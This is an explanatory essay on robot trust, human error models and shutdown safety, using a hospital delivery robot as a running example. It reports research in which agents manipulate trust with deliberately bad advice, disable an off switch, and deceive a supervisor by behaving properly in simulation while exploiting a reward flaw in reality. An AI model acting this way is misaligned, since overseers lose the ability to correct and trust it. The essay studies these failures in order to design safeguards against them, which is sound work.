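A robot can learn to exploit trust without anyone programming it to. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) study people who infer a robot's goal by assuming that it acts optimally. If the robot accounts for this assumption, it can choose actions to influence people's impressions. In the user study, this made the robot more communicative and people more involved, so the influence isn't always harmful.

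*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before searching a building. If the robot uses a model in which people with low trust do the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy is sometimes to give bad advice so that they will reject it. The bad advice also lowers their trust further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of its later recommendations. If the robot instead uses a model in which people with low trust ignore it and use their own judgement, its best policy no longer includes this manipulation.

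The researchers mostly corrected the behaviour by rewarding the robot for advice that turned out to be right, with the largest rewards early in the mission. But the robot still manipulated people at the last building, where their future trust no longer mattered to the task. Designers should therefore inspect both the planner's model of the person and the policy it produces, particularly near the end of a task. Formal limits on how a system may influence its overseers are another possible safeguard.

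Deliberately dropping bottles to protect the glass is also manipulation, because it gives the person false evidence about how well the robot handles bottles. Her lower trust might match the robot's ability with the glass, but that ability didn't cause her to trust it less, so her trust isn't calibrated in the stricter sense. She may also start stopping the robot from lifting bottles it can handle. If she finds out, she will have reason to doubt that its later failures are real.

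### Stating the limits plainly

Robots can instead tell people honestly what they are likely to get wrong. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives the example of a robot about to put a drinks can in a basket. The robot estimates a 60% chance of success, warns that it may drop the can on the counter, and reports that it succeeded seven times out of ten on a similar task. A person who reads this can decide to move the can herself.

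However, people don't always make good use of such statements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some first learned that blurring or rotating a picture could change the system's answer. Learning this had a small and inconsistent effect, compared with receiving minimal information, on how well their trust in each assessment matched the system's performance. The match also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases.

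Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introductory information added about 3%. But part of the cases' apparent effect on calibration is arithmetic, because if everyone gives the same trust rating, those who happened to see worse predictions will be further off. The cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

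Those participants never found out which assessments were correct, which may be why they didn't improve. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), by contrast, 200 people predicted whether an AI system would be right, and they improved over 50 rounds. They learned to correct for a system that was overconfident or underconfident, although many struggled when high confidence meant the system was likely to be wrong. A warning is therefore more useful if people can soon compare it with what happens, as the nurse can when the robot announces a left turn.

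Robots can also acknowledge their failures after they happen. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that froze, misplaced pieces or failed to grip them. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, even if it couldn't identify the problem. A robot that drops a bottle to lower trust would therefore have a reason not to acknowledge it. Apologizing is also risky, because it can raise trust without making the robot more reliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) suggests that after repeated errors a robot should start checking its work, ask a person to confirm its actions or use a safer fallback.

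Asking for help is another honest option. When the grocery robot asked, the supervisor collected the object by remote control. Mangalindan and colleagues scored this as 1, a successful attempt by the robot as 3, a failure as −4 and an unrequested intervention as 0. On difficult shelves, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt had an expected score of 1.25. Supervisors let it try 94% of the time when they trusted it and 43% when they didn't, which lowers the expected score to about 1.18 with trust and 0.54 without. Since asking scores 1, the robot should ask when trust is low and try when it is high.

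The computed policy was to try only if the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. The simple comparison gives almost the same threshold, so planning for future trust seems to have added little. In a second experiment with 18 people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help. But the robot has a 25% chance of failure whether or not the supervisor trusts it, and under this policy it stops asking for help once she does. In a task with more dangerous failures, a warning would be most useful when she trusts the robot.

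In a related experiment, Mangalindan and Srivastava gave supervisors a second task (*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, 2024). Their model suggests that people interrupt difficult work more often when both trust and engagement are low, so a request for help may also be worthwhile when the nurse is busy.

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors using a simulated diagnostic assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the doctors' task and a science quiz. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they didn't help people who were rejecting correct ones.

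This approach requires measuring trust accurately. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every question, and found that they couldn't reliably identify very high or low trust from people's interactions alone. Mangalindan and colleagues had more success. Their estimates generally rose with people's own ratings, but nobody in their study rated their trust below 3 out of 10. A hospital can't ask its nurses to rate their trust after every delivery. It would be safer to show the brake readings to everyone than to show them only to nurses the robot classifies as too trusting.

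People can also see a robot's limits without being deceived. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends structured first sessions in which users experience what a robot can't do before they use it unsupervised. The hospital could fit worn brake pads, tell the nurses what it had done, and let them hear the grinding as the robot slowed in an empty corridor. The nurses would learn that the robot can fail and what a failing brake sounds like. If the robot staged the same failure without telling them, they might learn to distrust brakes that were working.

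## Allowing for users' errors of judgement

Honest explanations and good training reduce people's mistakes but don't eliminate them, so the designer also has to allow for a nurse who sometimes misjudges the robot. She may stop a sound run or miss a faulty one. The robot can plan around needless stops, for example by taking route B. Missed faults are harder to plan around, because the record is the same whether she overlooked worn brakes or had nothing to object to.

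### Errors that cause false alarms

People often give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The humans made errors 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting the success of business students, and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by airline passengers. Of the 741 people who watched both perform before choosing, 610 saw the model do better. In all four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had watched both were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

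In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Inflated expectations may partly explain the lower confidence in the model, since newcomers to the airline task expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right.

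These participants made one choice for all their later forecasts, which is more like banning the robot from the ward than halting it once. But after seeing the robot clip a trolley, a nurse might well halt it on later runs when it is in no danger of hitting anything.

People can also reject a plan because of one bad step without considering what the step leads to. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people plan two to eight moves through a small network in which each move won or lost points. Players tended to stop considering a sequence when they came to a large loss. This did no harm in one group, where an equally good sequence always avoided the loss, but players in the other two groups did it even though it lost them points. A model in which players always look ahead to the end predicted 77% of choices, and one that added this habit and a learned attraction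 to places where they had done well predicted 91%.

A coding agent that deletes forty files before writing their replacements could provoke a halt for this reason, as could a robot that begins a delivery by driving away from the ward. But the first steps aren't always the problem. In sequences of four or five moves, players found the best sequence more often when the large loss came in the first half than when it came in the second. The designer should therefore look for the most alarming step, wherever it comes. (The players were also planning their own moves, which may differ from watching a robot's.)

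First impressions can lead users to trust the robot too little or too much. Suppose the robot fails once in 20 deliveries, and a nurse gives each of the first three deliveries five times as much weight as each later one. The true success rate is 95%, but she will estimate it at 84% if the failure came first and 97% if it came last. She will tend to stop too many sound runs in the first case and to miss faults in the second.

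There is little evidence for this error. Chen and colleagues suggested a primacy effect but didn't test for one. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists how recently a system failed among the influences on trust, which would give the latest events more weight. A designer should measure which pattern applies in a given ward before building either pattern into the human model.

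### Errors that let faults through

The more reliable an automated system is, the less likely its supervisor is to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Endsley, an expert on how people work with automation, calls this the *automation conundrum* and considers it the central difficulty of supervision. She traces it to poor vigilance, changes in the information people receive, and the difference between doing a task and passively watching it. Supervisors of reliable systems are therefore slow to notice a problem and to work out what the system is doing.

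Endsley cites California's records of self-driving tests, in which Waymo's cars averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. At 30 miles an hour, driving 5,596 miles takes about 187 hours. Her presentation reports no experiment, but its argument fits Anthropic's test, in which testers refused fewer planted commands as a session went on.

Supervisors may also ignore rare events. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* describes a three-step game in which risky moves had one likely outcome and two less likely ones. Players saved effort by planning fewer steps ahead and ignoring the unlikely branches. A nurse who does the same will ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance of brake failure, even though she is there largely to catch such failures.

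Over-trust has a similar effect even on people who are paying attention, like the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, who accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines how over-trust affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an agent learns from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A person who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but if the trained car is less than perfect, it may go over the edge. Someone who underestimates a good car makes the opposite mistake and chooses the longer road.

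Dandekar and colleagues also confirmed with human participants that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the preferences they state, and that simple priming can change both. Introducing the robot carelessly could therefore distort a nurse's judgement before the robot makes its first delivery.

### Accommodate, inform or redesign

The designer can respond to a user's error by having the system work around it, giving the user information that corrects it, or changing the controls and displays so that the error is less likely or less harmful.

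| Error | Accommodate it | Correct it with information | Change the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up after one mistake | Use route B for a while | State how often the robot fails | Offer milder controls besides the halt |
| Overweighting early events | Start with a typical mix of jobs | Report the whole record | Keep a running tally on the screen |
| Rejecting a plan for one bad step | Reorder the steps | Say what the step is for | Show the final result beside each step |
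| Losing track of the situation | Slow down where a fault would do most harm | Summarise recent events when something changes | Show the robot's state and next move |
| Over-trust | Add automatic checks | State specific risks | Ask for a decision before risky steps |

When people give up on an imperfect system, the remedy with the best evidence is changing the interface. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had people forecast pupils' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could change the forecasts were also more accurate, because they relied more on the model.

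In a second experiment, with 816 people, being able to adjust a model made people more likely to use it, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly affected the result. 47% used the model when they couldn't adjust it, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2. Everyone knew the model's average error in advance, yet 53% of those who couldn't adjust the model still chose not to use it.

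The hospital could apply this by adding buttons that make the robot slow down, keep to one side or wait. A nurse who is uneasy but not alarmed could then press one of these instead of halting the robot. The buttons have to work, because a dummy control would deceive her. She might also press "slow" when the robot has a fault that calls for a stop, so the designer has to count missed faults as well as halts.

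Dietvorst and colleagues found another effect that could hide faults. People who saw the model's forecast before giving their own differed from it by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see it first. Seeing the forecast made people more accurate because the model was better than they were. If the model had been faulty, seeing its forecast would have moved theirs towards its mistakes.

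When one step in a plan could wrongly alarm the user, it is often best to change the plan to allow for that error. For example, an agent that writes the replacement files before deleting the originals does the same work and is safer to halt. If the order can't change, the agent has to explain the step, which takes up the user's attention every time.

When a supervisor lets faults through, relying on her less is a poor way to allow for her errors if it leaves her with even less to do. Automatic checks are worth having, but they make the system more reliable, which Endsley argues makes the supervisor less alert. A reminder to pay attention probably does little for someone who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks. A display of what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next gives the supervisor something to check, and leaving her a few real decisions keeps her involved.

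### Why the human model will be wrong

All of these responses depend on knowing which error a person is making, and her behaviour may not reveal it. The earlier formula for the nurse on route A gave a 40% chance of a halt when she put the chance of a fall at 45%. Two other nurses, with different reasons, would halt the robot just as often:

| Nurse | Her estimate of the chance of a fall | Value of a fall to her | Value of a finished delivery to her | Chance of a halt | Chance of a halt after she hears about the turn |
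|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about the turn | 45% | −20 | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| Very worried about falls | 10% | −125 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Doesn't want robots on the ward | 10% | −20 | −1.7 | 40% | 40% |

Once the mistaken nurse hears about the turn, she lowers her estimate of the chance of a fall to 10% and halts fewer runs. The other two nurses already knew about the turn. If the robot treated the very worried nurse as mistaken, it would keep explaining something she understood and ignore the possibility that she is right about how bad a fall could be.

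*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R, so even perfect knowledge of how a person would act in every situation doesn't reveal what she wants.

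Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. If p and R fit the nurse's behaviour, reversing both signs gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple. A nurse who wants to protect patients and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to harm them and always picks the action that defeats her purpose. Another simple explanation is that she wants nothing and presses the button by reflex.

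Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it can't derive from observation alone. The table depends on the assumption that hearing about the turn changes the nurse's beliefs but not her wishes. This is reasonable, and people make such assumptions about one another all the time, but the designer should write it down so that others can dispute it.

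A system can also be wrong about what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. At worst, a robot with the wrong list of options infers the opposite of what the person wants. If the hospital robot assumes that the nurse knows about the "slow" button when nobody has shown it to her, it will interpret each halt as a rejection of slowing down.

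### How much a wrong model matters

Some mistakes a robot makes about people are harmless. Milli and colleagues, whose simulations favoured erring on the side of obedience, also examined a robot that misjudges how erratic a person is. Suppose a nurse sends the robot along route B nine times as often as along route A. Under the softmax rule with noise β, route B is worth β × ln 9 more to her than route A, which is 2.2 if β is 1 and 4.4 if β is 2. She prefers route B either way, so a robot that acts on the preferences that make her orders most probable does the same thing whichever β it assumes.

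The robot that is optimal when its model is correct lacks this protection. It combines her orders with its prior beliefs about what people want, and β determines how much weight the orders get. If it wrongly thinks she chooses almost at random, it will mostly follow its prior beliefs.

The protection also has limits. If the designer has fixed the penalty for route B's extra time at 3 on the same scale, a preference of 2.2 doesn't justify the trip but one of 4.4 does, so β matters again. The result also assumes that the person's errors are random. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested simulated people with systematic errors, such as shortsightedness. Treating them all as merely noisy made the inferred preferences much less accurate, and this had a far larger effect than the kind of irrationality did.

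Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct human model is good enough for inferring a person's preferences. They first prove that it may not be in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observations and any margin of error, however small, there could be a person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation but whose preferences the system gets badly wrong. However, her behaviour would have to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

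Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The constant c comes from an assumption about how smoothly behaviour depends on preferences. Roughly, the assumption is that if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further won't make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this assumption, but it seemed to hold for many natural biases.

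The researchers tested the result with simulated people who were shortsighted or who overestimated their control over events, and with ten real people playing a lunar-landing game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers shifted the model's assumptions from a near-perfect pilot towards these players, it steadily got better at estimating where they were trying to land.

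Later work is more pessimistic. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that no realistic model will ever be completely free of such errors. The two sets of findings are compatible, because Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes smooth behaviour and a single set of preferences that fits the data best, and a designer can't easily check either assumption for a nurse.

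Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the model's average error over the situations that people usually encounter. A model could have a low average error and still be badly wrong about how a nurse reacts to grinding brakes.

This is another reason to set the value of a delivery separately and use the human model only to predict h. Errors in h do limited damage. If the estimate for route A with an explanation is off by 0.1, the route's expected value is off by 1.4.

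### Choosing a route when the chance of a halt is uncertain

In the earlier comparison, h was 0.10 for route A with an explanation and 0.05 for route B. Suppose the designer knows only that h is between 0.05 and 0.35 on route A and between 0.02 and 0.10 on route B. The expected value is 9 − 14h for route A and 7 − 8h for route B.

| | Lowest h | Central estimate | Highest h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A with an explanation | 8.3 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
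| Route B | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

A *robust* choice does well even if the estimates are wrong. The most cautious version picks the route with the better worst case, which is route B, at 6.2 against 4.1. If the central estimates are right, choosing route B loses 1.0 on every delivery.

A less pessimistic rule is to minimise the maximum regret, which is the most the robot could lose by taking one route instead of the other. The maximum regret is 2.7 for route A and 2.1 for route B, so this rule also favours route B, but by a small margin.

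Both rules depend heavily on the ends of the ranges, which are often guesses. If the highest plausible h on route A were 0.20 instead of 0.35, the two worst cases would be equal. A nervous designer can make almost any robot too cautious by widening a range.

Caution is therefore most useful temporarily, while the robot collects evidence. If it tries route A on 50 deliveries that aren't urgent and staff halt five of them, the designer can be fairly confident that h is below 0.20, because five or fewer halts would occur less than 5% of the time if h were 0.20. If h is really 0.35, each delivery by route A loses about 2.5 compared with route B, but the robot would soon detect this from the halts and could end the trial early.

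If halts are harmless, there is much less need to know h. When the robot always stops in an alcove and a person can release it, a halted delivery on route A is worth 7, counting the time spent on the explanation. The route is then worth 9 − 2h, or 8.3 in the worst case, which is better than route B at its best. This works whether the nurse is mistaken, very worried or hostile to robots.

### Predicting what a well-informed person would decide

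The system could also predict what the nurse would do if she knew the relevant facts. In a method such as MILE, which learns a person's mental model, the designer could replace the nurse's estimate of the risk of a fall with a more accurate one and run the formula again. For the mistaken nurse, the chance of a halt drops from 40% to 10%, so explaining the turn is worthwhile. For the very worried nurse, it stays at 40%, so an explained trip along route A is worth only 3.4 and the robot should take route B.

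*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers some support for distinguishing informed preferences from uninformed ones. It cites earlier research in which inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about their education, and correcting the theories changed the preferences. It proposes a modest rule that a system's policy is acceptable only if, on average, it doesn't increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. Where reliable evidence exists, the system may also help reduce those errors. Under this rule, the robot may tell the nurse about the turn but may not encourage a false belief that keeps her from pressing the button.

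It is hard to decide which facts the imaginary well-informed nurse knows. If the robot assumes she believes what it believes, she will share its factual mistakes. Suppose the real nurse hears the brakes grinding, but the robot has no sensor for that sound. The robot will predict that a well-informed nurse would have let it pass, and it will class the real nurse's halt as an error.

Some methods for learning from people could make this worse. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* describes earlier work in which a robot gives less weight to corrections that its current model explains poorly. This protects the robot from learning the wrong lesson from them, but such a correction may be the first sign of a fault the designer didn't anticipate. The safeguard that Milli and colleagues tested is better here because it treats repeated disagreement as evidence that the robot's model is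 missing something.

Labels can also be highly accurate and still be unsafe. On route A, 80% of the nurse's halts are false alarms, so a system that labelled all her halts as errors would be right 80% of the time but would dismiss every fault she caught. The hospital should therefore have someone inspect the robot after a sample of the halts it labels as mistaken, including some that seem obviously wrong.

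The robot may use a prediction of what the nurse would decide if well informed to guide its plans, including which route it takes and what it explains, but it must never use that prediction to cancel a stop she has ordered. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the prediction out of the system that carries out the stop. If the robot predicts that the nurse has made a mistake, it should stop anyway, show her its next turn and its brake readings, and wait for a person to release it.

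## Keeping the system from evading its overseers

A robot that always obeys the stop button can still end up in situations where the nurse rarely presses it. If the robot is rewarded for fewer interruptions, it can get the same score by weakening her oversight as by reducing false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs on route A are faulty, and the nurse stops 90% of the faulty runs and 40% of the sound ones, for a total of 450 stops. If the robot explains its turn and her false-alarm rate falls to 10%, she makes 180 stops and misses 10 faults. If the robot instead weakens her oversight so that she stops only 40% as many faulty runs and 40% as many sound runs as before, she also makes 180 stops but misses 64 faults.

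Even without that reward, a robot that aims only at good deliveries has a reason to evade the nurse. On route A, false alarms lose more value than catching faults saves, so weakening her oversight raises the average value of a run from 3.4 to 5.56. But the robot may be relying on wrong figures. If the brakes have worn and 30% of runs are faulty, the button saves more than it loses, so weakening it does harm.

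Checking that a system obeys shutdown requests won't reveal whether it prevents people from making them. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of whether AI agents comply with such requests, acknowledges that an agent could manipulate its operator into never making one and still score as fully compliant.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error from rewards. It earns 1 for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it back in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task.

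Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't stop it from eventually learning to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, so that in the training record the agent appears to have chosen to stop.

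Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for estimating Q, the value of taking an action. After each step, both adjust their estimate towards

reward + γ × value of the next action

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best next action available, even if the agent did something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took.

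At the entrance to route A, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth −4, and the nurse forces a stop 40% of the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values the route at 10, while Sarsa values it at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4. They value route B at 7 and 6.6, respectively, so the robot takes route A if it uses Q-learning and route B if it uses Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one a person forced.

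The proof requires that early in training the agent sometimes carries on after someone presses the button, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward. An agent that always stops at the same point would never find out what lies beyond it.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave two questions open. An agent ought to prepare for scheduled shutdowns, such as one every night at two o'clock, but their definition doesn't cover this. They also don't know whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. The second question matters more today because developers train language-model agents largely with methods of this kind.

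### Chosen actions and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any case in which an agent's actions differ from the ones its policy chose. Their *modified-action MDP* adds one component to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that the agent actually takes action *a* in state *s* when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability the policy assigns to *a*. On route A, the policy always chooses to continue, but the robot continues only 60% of the time and stops 40% of the time. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects or simulates a policy before letting it run.

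An agent can gain from avoiding such changes in two ways. With an *adversarial state incentive*, it has a reason to steer towards situations where people interfere less. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it has a reason to adopt a policy that looks acceptable to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives, which all lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary MDP:

| Objective | What it assumes about the next action | State incentive | Policy incentive |
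|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Nothing; it compares the total rewards that policies earn | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality, used by Q-learning | The agent takes the best one | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | The agent takes the one its policy chooses | No | No |
| Empirical policy value, used by ordinary Sarsa | The agent takes the one that people let it take | Yes | No |

Q-learning ignores interruptions because of the equation it solves:

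Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so it can't affect the solution. Interruptions change which actions the agent gets to try, but not what any action is worth once taken. If the agent still tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the same values as it would without interruptions.

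Direct reward maximisation treats the policy as a black box. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward. A variant that people stop less often tends to earn more, so the method favours it regardless of why people stop it less.

The empirical objective accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one. In some problems, no policy satisfies this objective.

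### What the agents learned

In the first experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent gets the opposite of what it chose.

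Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards here follow from the payoffs:

- **Q-learning and virtual Sarsa** chose reality and exploited the flaw in both settings. The supervisor caught them, and they averaged −2.6.
- **Empirical Sarsa** also exploited the flaw in both settings, but it chose the simulation, where there was no oversight. It averaged 0.6.
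- **Evolution strategies** chose reality, did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. They averaged 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that did the task properly in both.

The agent that deceived its supervisor scored highest. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents may be preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

They also used two tests from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, an agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. No algorithm got both right, because drunkenness and interruption both make an agent's actions differ from the ones it chose. A robot that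 ignores all such differences would also not learn to protect its steering from damage, so the designer has to decide which differences count as part of the task.

The results for the off switch were less stable than the theory suggests. Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. The proofs also assume that the agent stores a separate value for every action in every state and tries every such action infinitely many times, conditions no hospital robot can meet.

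### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

Agents that are safely interruptible alone may not be when they are together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. The cars get rewards for speed and a small penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but when it snows and he needs to slow down, he is afraid to.

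Bob never interrupts his own car, so making it ignore its own interruptions would not help. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that what each agent learns from a given situation and set of actions not depend on whether any agent was interrupted. Q-learning meets this condition if every agent observes every other agent's actions. If each agent observes only its own actions, it learns the effects of other agents' interruptions as if they were features of the world.

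They propose telling every agent when any agent is interrupted, and leaving those steps out of training. Discarding data can bias learning, but they prove that under their model of interruptions it doesn't change the estimated effects of each action. Interruptions can still affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour the agents settle into. The method would also discard a lot of data in a hospital with many robots, because halting one robot would remove that moment from every robot's training.

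### The price of ignoring interruptions

An agent that ignores interruptions can't use them to learn which behaviour alarms people. With Q-learning, the hospital robot keeps choosing route A no matter how often the nurse halts it, and it never learns to explain its turn.

Methods such as LaND and RLIF learn from halts, but they can't distinguish good behaviour from weak oversight. In work by Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated lander avoided interventions by never landing. They model the chance of an intervention as a fixed function of the situation and the action, so a situation where the supervisor can't see a fault looks as good as one where there is no fault. Their remedy, a penalty for departing from an earlier policy, would discourage new forms of evasion but preserve any the earlier policy already had.

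A system can ignore interruptions when learning what its actions are worth and still be aware of them. Knowing that someone has taken over helps it restart safely, as with the drones that Conrad and colleagues tested, even if halts don't affect its choice of route.

### Utility indifference

One way to remove the system's reason for evasion is *utility indifference*, which gives the system an extra reward after a halt to make up for what it expected to earn by continuing. If a halted delivery on route A is worth −4 and a finished one 10, the extra reward is 14, so the robot gets a total of 10 whether or not the nurse stops it.

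Because of this, the robot plans as though it will never be halted. Carey and Everitt describe the gaps this leaves. The robot has no reason to maintain its stop button, which matters only if someone halts the robot, and it may hand work to other agents that won't stop when told.

*Causal indifference* fixes the second problem. The system plans for both being halted and continuing, but gives these outcomes weights that its actions can't change. It therefore prepares to stop and avoids creating agents that won't stop.

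Neither method gives the system a reason to keep people well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system can earn a small reward by manipulating a person. Half the time she would prefer it to shut down, but once manipulated she may not ask it to. Both kinds of indifferent system manipulate her because they have no reason to avoid it. The result is worth −1/4 to her on average, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

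### Giving no credit for weaker oversight

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more selective approach. It calls part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as people's political beliefs are. The system gets credit for what an action achieves, except through changes to the delicate part. To calculate this, the designer scores the action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour. The default can come from simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule about how things normally change, or holding the delicate part at its present value.

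In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed, pushing earns nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

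For the hospital robot, the delicate part could be the nurse's ability to watch and stop it. The table uses the earlier values for a sound run. As before, weakened oversight means she makes 40% as many stops, which lowers the chance of a halt on route A from 0.40 to 0.16.

| Choice | Actual value | Score if halts are ignored | Score with her oversight held at normal | Score with her beliefs held fixed too |
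|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4.4 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Route B | 6.6 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Route A with an explanation | 7.6 | 9 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Route A with weakened oversight | 7.8 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

A robot that maximises the actual value weakens its human supervisor's oversight. A robot that ignores halts because it uses Q-learning or utility indifference gains nothing by weakening her oversight, but it also never explains itself. If the designer holds her oversight at its normal level, the robot's best choice is to explain itself. If the designer also holds her beliefs fixed, the robot gains nothing by informing her, so it takes route B.

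The third scoring rule is the best of these, but it rewards any message that prevents halts, including a false one. The designer should therefore decide what the screen shows, including the brake readings, and let the robot choose only whether to pause and display it.

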